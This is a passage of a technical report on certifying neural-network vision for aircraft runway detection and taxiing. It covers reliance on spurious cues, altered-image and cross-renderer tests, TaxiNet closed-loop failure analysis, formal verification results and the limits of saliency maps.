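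In each case, the answer depends on the ODD or the exact task, and it cannot be determined from the pictures alone. Bell and Wang (2024) reach a similar conclusion about machine learning in general in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They found that researchers rarely apply a formal causal definition when they call a correlation spurious. Instead, they judge whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a person would use it, and whether it is socially or ethically harmful. These standards conflict for terrain at a single airport, because a landmark is not part of the runway, but it generalises to every approach in the ODD and pilots use landmarks too.

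The developers therefore have to decide which cues count as content, and record that decision before they test. Otherwise, a team that finds that its network relies on terrain can reclassify terrain as relevant and report a pass.

### The form of a requirement

An ordinary performance requirement limits error and does not mention cues. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. A reliance requirement for the runway network could read:

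> At every camera position in the ODD, no output corner shall move by more than 0.5 pixels when haze, sun angle or colour grading changes within the listed ranges, provided all four corners remain locatable.

This is a worst-case bound on R. The listed ranges need units a tester can apply. Cappi and colleagues describe translating weather conditions into image properties such as brightness and contrast, each with a range and, where it matters, a distribution. The range may also have to depend on the image's content, because an amount of haze that is normal at six kilometres would be strange at three hundred metres.

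The 0.5-pixel figure has to come from how the position is used. If two corners on opposite sides of the runway each move outwards by half a pixel, the apparent width grows by one pixel. For a runway ten pixels wide at 3 km, the computed distance would be too short by about 30 m at 1 km, 270 m at 3 km and 1,000 m at 6 km. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so using the same pixel limit at every distance would be too loose far from the runway or needlessly strict near it. A better requirement would set the acceptable position error at each distance and derive the pixel limit from it.

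A network that always gave the same answer would satisfy any such bound, so the developers also need a requirement for content. When the runway's true corners move in the image and the nuisance stays fixed, the output corners must move with them, to within a stated number of pixels.

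## What tests and altered images can show

Most developers will first have evidence from the network's error on held-out images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, place this test after the developers have settled on a single trained model. The best score among several models is partly luck, and they warn that anyone who scores several models on the same test set must control this carefully, or the test no longer supports a guarantee about new data.

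### Cues that survive the split

A held-out test can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue stops predicting the answer in some of the test images, which depends on how the developers divided the data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a landing study that split its images by runway. This prevents a network from scoring well by memorising individual runways, but if every renderer supplies images to both the training and test sets, its colours will appear in both. If those colours help predict the runway's position in the frame, a network that uses them will score better on the test set as well as in training.

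In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The resulting models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

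Their medical example is closer to the runway problem. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting values. The copies differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Moving a runway network from rendered training images to pictures from an aircraft's camera is a similar change.

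D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" when it can produce many networks with equally good held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. In certification, results from altered images therefore apply only to the exact weights tested. If the developers retrain the network, even on the same data, they need to repeat the tests. Training several copies and comparing them is another check that takes little extra effort. Wide disagreement on hazy images would mean that the training data did not determine how the network handles haze. Close agreement is less informative, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

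### Changing one thing and keeping the runway still

A tester can measure the reliance R directly by comparing the network's outputs on an image and an altered copy. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation, and software testers call it metamorphic testing. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), testers developed metamorphic testing for problems where the correct output is hard to define. Testers only need to know how the two outputs should be related. The paper's examples come from cars and drones, and include changes of lighting and weather in driving images.

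For the runway network and haze, the steps would be:

1. Choose a camera position in the ODD and produce a clear image and a hazy one, with the same camera, airport and runway.
2. Confirm that the true corners fall on the same pixels in both images, and that all four are still locatable through the haze.
3. Run the frozen network on both images and record R, the shift in pixels of the corner that moves furthest.
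4. Repeat at many distances and airports and at several strengths of haze, and report the largest shifts as well as the average.
5. Repeat with control edits, to find how much of R comes from the editing itself.

The same steps work for sun angle, colour and background. A background swap needs extra care because it may move the horizon, which Valentin and colleagues count as content.

The simplest control edit passes the image through the editing software with the strength set to zero, so any shift in the corners comes from compression or resizing. Another control makes a change of the same size and sharpness somewhere it should not matter, such as an empty field. Unedited images can also confirm a result. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the side marking that had misled TaxiNet, the aircraft taxied successfully, but the patch itself might have affected the network. The aircraft also succeeded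 from the same starting point at night, in unedited images where the marking was dark, which makes it less likely that the patch explains the result.

Altered images can also be unrealistic. *FACTOR* (2026), a study of general object detection, darkens images by raising each pixel value to a power, and imitates haze by blending the image with a uniform field. These edits leave shapes in place, so a change in the network's output can reasonably be attributed to sensitivity to appearance. But real haze reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. In the usual physical model, a fraction t = e^(−βd) of an object's contrast survives over a distance d, where β is the density of the haze. With β = 0.5 per kilometre, grass 300 m away keeps 86% of its contrast and a runway 3 km away keeps 22%. A uniform blend that halved contrast everywhere would leave the runway with more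 than twice the contrast it would have in this haze, so a network could pass the test and fail in real haze.

Testing a detector at several fog strengths can show how early its performance starts to drop, which testing only in clear air and thick fog would miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added synthetic fog at ten strengths to footage of drones. A detector's score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of that drop occurred in light to moderate fog.

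Thick fog also hides the drone, so that drop does not measure reliance. Training a second detector on both clear and foggy images helped separate the two effects. It scored 9.1% worse than the first in clear air but better at every strength of fog, so the foggy images still contained information the first detector had failed to use. In the thickest fog both detectors did badly, probably because little information remained.

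### Taking the runway away

Another test erases the runway from the image and leaves everything else. A detector that puts a box around each runway should now report none, so the tester measures how often it still reports one. The Stanford network always outputs four corners, so the tester has to measure instead how close they stay to where the runway was.

This distance needs a baseline, such as the error from always guessing the average runway position. If that guess is 60 pixels off, and the model's corners are 2 pixels off on intact images and 12 pixels off after the erasure, the model would be getting most of the location from the surroundings. If its error rose to about 60 pixels after the erasure, it would be getting almost none of the location from them.

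Editing artefacts are especially troublesome when a network predicts runway corners. A patch cut to the shape of the runway also has four corners, and the network may detect those instead. The tester can check for this by pasting a patch of the same shape into a field and seeing whether the predicted corners move to it. A better option is to use a simulator to render the airport without a runway.

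A network that can predict the runway's corners with the runway removed from the image may still use the runway's edges when they are visible, so the removal test doesn't show which cues it normally uses. To check, the tester can move the runway 10 pixels to the right and leave the surroundings in place. If the predicted corners also move 10 pixels, the network is following the runway, but if they move only 3, it is mostly following something else.

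### LARD 2.0 and transfer between image sources

In a cross-domain test, developers train a network on images from some sources or renderers and test it on images from another. The LARD 2.0 dataset suits this because Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same list of camera positions in five sources. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps are virtual globes built on satellite pictures, while X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator are flight simulators. The dataset covers about 980 runways at 260 airports, seen from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, always in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 pictures per runway from each source. After they discarded faulty ones, about 110,000 remained in total, ranging from roughly 18,000 for Bing Maps to 26,000 for Flight Simulator.

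The shared camera positions also allow a direct test in which only the renderer changes. However, the sources disagree by a few metres about where runways are, and a 3 m disagreement at a distance of 3 km moves a corner by about 0.9 pixels in the full image, which exceeds the half-pixel limit in the example requirement. Bougacha and colleagues therefore calibrated the runway coordinates separately for each source. A tester should measure the network's error against each source's own labels and compare those errors rather than the raw outputs, which should differ slightly between sources.

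Bougacha and colleagues' benchmark tests detectors that draw boxes around runways rather than locate their corners. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed runways, false alarms and how well the boxes fit. This score can be misleading near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). On runways inside the ODD, a detector trained only on such runways scored 0.70, while one also trained on runways just outside the ODD scored 0.63. Much of the gap arose because correct detections of the outside runways were counted as false alarms. When Bougacha and colleagues counted these detections as correct, both detectors scored about 0.69.

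The transfer test used eleven detectors of the same design: one trained on each source, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources. Those trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps transferred well to each other, which makes sense because both drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Google Earth Studio, which adds 3D buildings to satellite pictures, was the best single source for training, and the detector trained on all five had the best average performance.

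The X-Plane result is good evidence of reliance on something peculiar to X-Plane, but it does not identify what. The cause could be colour, pavement texture or how the simulator models runways in three dimensions. Good transfer would not rule out shortcuts, since all five sources could share one. For instance, they all show runways in good weather, with camera positions drawn from the same ranges.

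### From rendered images to real ones

All five LARD 2.0 sources are synthetic, so transfer among them is only limited evidence of how a detector will perform on real camera images. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested transfer from synthetic to real images using photographs taken from an aircraft. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images, another on 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, and others on mixtures of the two. The test images were real and came from eight airports absent from all the training sets. Average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 58.6 for real training images, 59.0 for synthetic ones and 65.3 for a simple mixture.

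Training on X-Plane alone worked surprisingly well here, given how badly it transferred in LARD 2.0. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their detector benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. The studies also differ in their detectors, images and scoring, so neither result is enough to predict how a different network trained on X-Plane images would perform on real camera images.

Chigot and colleagues then tested on real night images, in which the runway keeps its shape but its colours and texture change. The detector trained on real daytime images fell to 15.2. A detector trained on synthetic images of both day and night reached 43.2 on the same night images, so they still contained useful information, and at least part of the first detector's failure came from depending on daytime appearance. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the synthetic training set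 was ten times larger and had more accurate labels.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built an approach simulator, point out in *PASS* that plausible-looking images do not establish that an error model developed in simulation applies in reality. This matters because real approach images are expensive, and developers may be tempted to rely on their simulator's realism instead. A set of rendered images can also be statistically close to real ones overall and still miss some kinds of scene. Zhu and colleagues offer their own similarity measure as limited evidence and say it is not a certified safety threshold. Running the same network on real and rendered images is a more direct test.

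### TaxiNet and errors that build up

The tests described so far evaluate one image at a time. In an aircraft, the network's output affects the steering, the steering changes the aircraft's position, and the position determines the next image. Researchers have studied this loop mostly with TaxiNet, which estimates the aircraft's heading error in degrees and its offset from the centreline in metres. Boeing developed the original TaxiNet for an experimental taxiing system. Chakraborty and Bansal used a version trained on X-Plane images.

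A steady error is often harmless in such a loop. In Chakraborty and Bansal's simulation, the rate of turn is

u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

where p is the estimated offset and θ the estimated heading error. If every estimate of p were wrong by 3 m in the same direction, the aircraft would settle 3 m from the centreline, where the formula gives no turn. A constant heading error of 5 degrees would have about the same effect. Neither would take the aircraft past the 10 m at which it leaves the runway. The dangerous errors grow as the aircraft strays, because each wrong turn then leads to a worse image.

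Chakraborty and Bansal calculated which starting states lead an aircraft using TaxiNet off the runway. They divided offset, heading and position along the runway into 101 values each, which gives about a million states. They then obtained the steering command for each state and worked backwards from the failures. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67 days to simulate a run from every state. They repeated the calculation for a hypothetical network with perfect estimates. Some starting states still led off the runway, so only the additional ones found with TaxiNet are attributed to its errors.

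Many of the failing images came from near the edge of the runway with the aircraft pointing away from the centre, so little of the runway was in view. Failures were also more common to the right of the centreline, where the camera, mounted on the right wing, captures less of the runway. These failures, like those on the poorly lit centreline at night, came from missing visual information rather than from a nuisance cue such as the side marking. The follow-up study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), compared several times of day and an overcast sky. It again found that well-lit runway markings caused failures, while the aircraft's own shadow in the evening made little difference.

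*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced Boeing's network and the camera with a table of probabilities, based on how often each true position led to each estimate in 11,108 images. In the resulting model, an aircraft can run off a taxiway even though the network confused left with right in only 8 images. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network most often placed it on the centreline, in 152 of 398 images (38%). When the aircraft was heading left, the network missed this 4.3% of the time. If both errors happen at once, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The chance of this is 0.38 × 0.043, or about 1.6%, for each time step the aircraft spends far to the left and heading left.

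The model assumes that the error at each step is independent of the others, which may be too optimistic. With the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network estimated a leftward heading 30% of the time. If these errors were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about seven in a million. But a marking or shadow that stays in view could make ten in a row nearly as likely as one. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and call relaxing this assumption a challenging task for future research.

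In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by separating Boeing's images into bright and dark. Heading estimates were right 91% of the time in bright images and 54% in dark ones. The team then calculated the worst-case chance that an aircraft very likely to start centred and straight would stray too far from the centreline within 40 time steps.

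| Lighting | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure does not describe performance in either bright light or the dark. Errors in the dark also tended to be in the same direction, so averaging successive images would not cancel them. Among images of a centred, straight aircraft, the network gave one particular wrong heading 44 times in bright light, against 964 correct answers, and 621 times in the dark, against 499 correct answers. Separating the images by brightness cannot show whether the network relied on brightness or the dark images had lost too much content. Testing the network on darkened copies of the bright images would help to distinguish these explanations.

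Similar studies of landing are less common. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) simulated an aircraft that lands using a network to find key points on the runway, and varied the ambient light and the position of the sun. On an approach, a constant pixel error causes a smaller position error as the aircraft gets closer, which should make landing more tolerant of such errors than taxiing. But the range of positions covered by the training data also narrows. LARD 2.0 covers positions up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline, which is about 157 m at 3 km and 52 m at 1 km. An aircraft flying parallel to the centreline and 100 m to one side is within this range at 3 km but leaves it well before 1 km.

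## What formal proofs can rule out

A developer who tests the runway network at ten strengths of haze learns how it behaves at those ten strengths, but a predicted corner could still jump at some strength in between. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. The developer specifies a set X of inputs and a property that the output of the network f should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X. The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X that violates the property. It may also stop without an answer, in which case the property could still be true.

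### Bounds worked by hand

Suppose a tiny network computes the horizontal position of one runway corner, in pixels, as

y = 2a − b + 0.1h

where a and b measure runway edges and h measures haze on a scale from −1 to 1. With a = 3 and b = 1, this becomes y = 5 + 0.1h. The last term lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so y lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Haze moves the answer by at most 0.1 pixels from its value at h = 0, and by at most 0.2 pixels between any two strengths of haze. This holds for all the infinitely many values of h in the range.

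Real networks also contain non-linear steps. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), so the interval [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. A verifier can pass intervals through the network layer by layer. The final interval must contain every answer the network could give, but it may be much wider than the actual range of answers.

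For example, let p = ReLU(1 + h) and q = ReLU(1 − h), and let the output be p + q. For h between −1 and 1 the output is always 2, so haze has no effect on it. Interval arithmetic gives p and q a range of [0, 2] each and their sum a range of [0, 4], because it doesn't account for q falling as p rises. If a second layer computes ReLU(p + q − 1) + ReLU(3 − p − q), the output is still always 2, but the interval widens to [0, 6]. Bounds tend to loosen like this with depth, so a verifier may fail to prove that haze has no effect on a network's output even when this is true.

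Verifiers have two main ways to tighten the bounds. They can keep each unit's bounds as a formula in h, so that the h in 1 + h cancels the h in 1 − h. They can also split the problem, for instance by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. With n undecided units, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools combine both techniques.

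### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, also called Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB and were exploring whether 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 MB, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

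The table shows five of the ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours in total |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
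| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The third property comes closest to showing what the network relies on. It covers speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and from 0 to 1,200 for the other aircraft, so neither speed can change the advice within the stated region. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also exposed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

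Verifiers have become much faster since then. At the 2026 competition, the ten properties were divided into 186 problems, each with a 116-second time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. On the competition's main set of problems, the winning tool gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. These counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but did not supply. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors inside Reluplex but did not claim that this made its answers certain. For certification,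 Cima and colleagues say that developers must ensure that a guarantee still holds after they move the network to the aircraft's computer. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Runway images with small changes

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because each input is a physical quantity. "Close ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for distance, direction, heading and speed. No range of pixel values defines "a runway in haze", so most proofs about images start from one image and allow small changes to it.

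*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applies formal verification to a network that draws a box around a runway. The tests used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, each 256 by 256 pixels, taken between about 0.6 and 2 km from the runway. The verifier had to prove that intersection over union stays at 0.5 or more for every permitted change to the image. This ratio is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the area they cover together.

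| Permitted change | Strength | Boxes with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel varies independently (white noise) | 0.0004 / 0.0006 / 0.0008 | 97% / 75% / 28% |
| All pixels brighten by the same amount | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.008 | 94% / 86% / 67% |
| Contrast changes across the whole image | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 83% / 59% / 38% |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The white-noise changes are smaller than a quarter of a step.

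These percentages depend on the method of proof as well as on the network. At a white-noise strength of 0.0004, Cohen and colleagues obtained 97% by combining linear bounds on the network with exact bounds on the overlap ratio. They obtained 25% with the same linear bounds but ordinary interval arithmetic for the ratio. Plain interval arithmetic through the network proved nothing. A low percentage may therefore mean only that the bounds were loose.

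The property is also weak compared with what a landing system needs. A box with the correct height and twice the correct width can score 0.5, yet an aircraft that computed its distance from that width would get half the true value. Cohen and colleagues intend the box only to tell a second network where to look for the corners. When they combined their results with published proofs for a second-stage network, the white-noise strength at which every case had a proof dropped from 0.0002 to 0.00000001.

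### Replacing the camera with a generative model

Proofs about small changes to single pictures also leave out the other pictures an aircraft would encounter as it moves. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to include them for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, as TaxiNet does. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They replaced the camera with a second network that produces images, and proceeded as follows:

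1. They collected 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained a generator, a network that takes the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error and produces a matching image. Two further inputs stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
3. They connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
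4. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that any generated image could cause.
5. From those angles they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The proof shows that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft's possible positions shrink to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The method was inconclusive for some starts near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where there is probably too little room to turn back.

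The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well these represent the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. The check showed that an alternative generator produced only views between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would have been easier to obtain but less useful, because it would have covered fewer images.

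Their check used simulator images from the same 200 metres, so it is not evidence about a real camera, another time of day or another part of the runway. Such a proof would not cover the side marking that misled TaxiNet in Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations unless the marking appeared in the training images. Even if a real image is close to a generated one, the steering network might respond very differently to the two. The developers could address this by also proving the property for every image within some distance of a generated one, and then showing that real images fall within that distance. Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with noise to future work.

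Later research has made the proofs stronger without removing this dependence. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a method that can analyse two control steps together, which loses less information than analysing them separately. In one taxiing problem, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft was safe after three seconds. The paper also includes a transformer generator and controller that use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. But according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is still no established mathematical model of the range of real images a system might encounter.

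### From a proof to a bound on reliance

For a nuisance that developers can write as a set, a proof gives an upper bound on worst-case reliance. For one scene, the set X might contain the image at every haze strength in a stated range. If a verifier proves that a corner's predicted horizontal position stays within an interval 0.3 pixels wide across X, and its vertical position within one 0.4 pixels wide, then changing the haze strength within that range can move the prediction by at most √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 pixels. If this holds for all four corners, the network meets the example requirement's half-pixel limit for that scene.

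The requirement applies to every camera position in the ODD, which is harder to prove. If the set includes different camera positions, the corners should move, and a single output interval no longer isolates the effect of haze. The verifier therefore has to compare two copies of the network that receive the same scene with different haze. Guy Katz's team tried a similar comparison with Reluplex, and it succeeded only on small networks. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that uses the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that can.

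Haze also shows why white noise is a poor substitute for a real nuisance. In haze that leaves a runway 3 km away with 22% of its contrast, a pixel that was 0.3 darker than the haze brightens by 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.23. That is nearly 300 times the strongest white noise in Cohen and colleagues' results. Allowing every pixel to vary independently by 0.23 would not help, because the allowed images would then include some in which the noise cancels the difference between runway and grass, and no network could find the runway's corners in those.

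Researchers in verification can reply that the set should follow the physics. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i in clear air, dᵢ the distance to whatever it shows, and A the brightness of the haze, the hazy value is

xᵢ e^(−βdᵢ) + A(1 − e^(−βdᵢ))

where β is the density of the haze. A simulator can supply the distances. Only β varies, so the set is a narrow curve through the space of images, and a verifier could treat the formula as an extra first layer of the network. Cohen and colleagues' brightness changes also have a single variable, and they obtained proofs for those at about ten times the strength of white noise. Snow is harder to describe, since it can cover any part of the markings. A generator trained on snowy pictures could stand in for a formula, but the proof would then depend on how well it represented real snow.

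Changes of viewpoint can also be described by formulas. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns homographies, the distortions that relate two views of a flat surface. A change of viewpoint moves the runway's corners in the image, so proofs about it would be more relevant to the requirement that the output follow the content. But the ranges in existing problems can be very small. One set in the 2026 competition involves camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

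### Size, and cues nobody listed

The competition includes a set of problems specifically for vision transformers, the type of network used at Stanford. Its two networks take images of 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth as many pixels as the runway network takes, and have at most 76,000 weights rather than millions. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. Another group of problems includes networks with up to 68 million weights, some containing vision transformers, but these networks have only five inputs because a generator produces the image. This suggests that the number of weights is not the only obstacle, and that proofs are more feasible for sets of images described by a few variables than for sets in which every pixel varies.

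Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find, though this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every pixel, classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that its answer stayed correct under those changes for 66.0% of all the photographs. When the same design was trained for changes of 8/255, it classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that its answer withstood these larger changes for 35.5%. An authority would have to decide whether the stronger guarantee was worth the additional errors on ordinary images.

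Of the two runway networks with identical test scores, one relies on the simulator's colours. If developers suspected this, they could define a range of colour changes, using a scale factor and an offset for each of red, green and blue, and use a verifier to bound how far the predicted runway corners can move. A tight bound would rule out strong sensitivity to those changes in the scenes examined. It would not rule out reliance on pavement texture or anything else outside the defined range. Tests are also limited to the cases they cover, but testing on images from a new source sometimes reveals a cue that developers had not suspected. A verifier checks only the changes developers specify, so they need another way to identify which cues to include.

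## What heat maps and named concepts can show

An attribution map, also called a heat map or saliency map, is one way to look for cues that nobody listed in advance. It scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on one of the network's outputs and displays the scores as colours over the image. EASA lists such maps among its explanation methods, so applicants may well offer them as evidence.

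In 2021, ZAL, an aviation research centre in Hamburg, started a project with certification in mind. The project was meant to display the image areas most relevant to a network's decisions, and its example was a program that finds landing sites for drones.

### How a map scores the pixels

Gradient methods use the same calculus as training, but apply it to the pixels instead of the weights. If y is one output of the network and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's score is the size of the slope ∂y/∂xᵢ, which measures how much y would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. For the runway network, y could be the horizontal position of one corner. The network outputs eight coordinates, so each image has eight maps, which can highlight different pixels.

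A plain gradient describes only very small changes. Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image b, often a black one, and blends it gradually into the real image x. The score of pixel i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the way)

These scores add up to the difference between the network's output on x and its output on b.

Masking methods cover parts of the picture and need no access to the weights. A popular one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works as follows:

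1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels covered.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible. The weight of each superpixel is its score.

Object detectors need an extra step because one image may contain several objects. *Det-LIME* (2026), developed for drone surveys of seals and seabirds, weights the detections so that the fitted sum describes one of them. It then focuses the scores spatially so that the map aligns with that object's box. On a runway image, focusing would make the map easier to read but could lower the score of a distant cue such as the skyline, so a reviewer should also ask for the unfocused scores.

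*Explainable Object Detection for Aircraft Visual Landing System Based on BE-LIME Method* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this family of methods to runways. Bougacha and colleagues cite it as a study of explainability for runway detectors trained on LARD, the predecessor of their own dataset. Such a detector only draws a box around the runway, so explaining its output gives little evidence of whether estimates of the runway's corners are accurate to within two pixels. All the synthetic images in the original LARD came from Google Earth Studio, so if a detector relied on that program's colours, there would be no synthetic images from another renderer for comparison.

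### What a reviewer sees on a runway image

Suppose covering the runway moves a predicted corner by 40 pixels on average, covering the sky moves it by 2, and covering any one field by 1. The map will show a bright runway on a dark background. A reviewer can reasonably conclude that the network needs something in that region, but the map doesn't show whether it needs the runway's edges, colour or texture. A network that relied on the simulator's pavement colour could produce much the same map.

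*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) points out that a heat map over the fuselage does not show whether a network that recognises aircraft types has learned separate features for the aircraft's shape, its markings or the visual context that happens to accompany them.

Some maps are also too coarse. Each embedding in the Stanford network represents a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. A runway less than ten pixels wide can fit inside one patch together with its markings and some grass, and a map with one score per patch cannot separate them.

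Cues spread over the whole image are even harder to see. Suppose one term in the network's calculation moves a corner by 0.5 pixels for every one-level rise in the image's mean brightness. The image has 50,176 pixels, so this term gives each pixel a gradient of only about 0.00001. A pixel on the runway's edge with a gradient of 0.01 will look a thousand times more important, and the rest of the map will be black. Yet brightening the whole image by ten levels would move the corner by 5 pixels through the brightness term alone.

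Adding up the scores within regions helps somewhat. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of covered copies grows, and found that they resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. A sky that fills 40% of the picture would receive about 40% of the brightness effect, so it would no longer look negligible. The reviewer would still have to guess whether the network was using the sky's brightness, its clouds or the horizon. Because the two methods are similar, agreement between them about an image should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

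LIME chooses the covered regions at random, so with fewer copies it can give different scores each time it explains the same answer. BayLIME, from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, reduces this inconsistency by combining the random samples with prior knowledge. Repeatable scores are easier to audit but may still be wrong.

### Checks on the maps themselves

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of heat-map methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so its maps should have changed. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, barely changed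 when the researchers scrambled the higher layers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

This is a particular danger with runways, which have long, straight, high-contrast edges. A method that mostly traces edges would produce a heat map with a convincing runway outline even if the network could not detect runways.

Defenders of the maps have criticised the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the results came from the choice of tasks rather than from the methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that strong signals from the intact lower layers tend to stay strong when the layers above are scrambled, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. It also showed that uninformative, noisy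 maps can score well on such tests. These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test alone. A developer can still run it on the runway network with little effort, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights.

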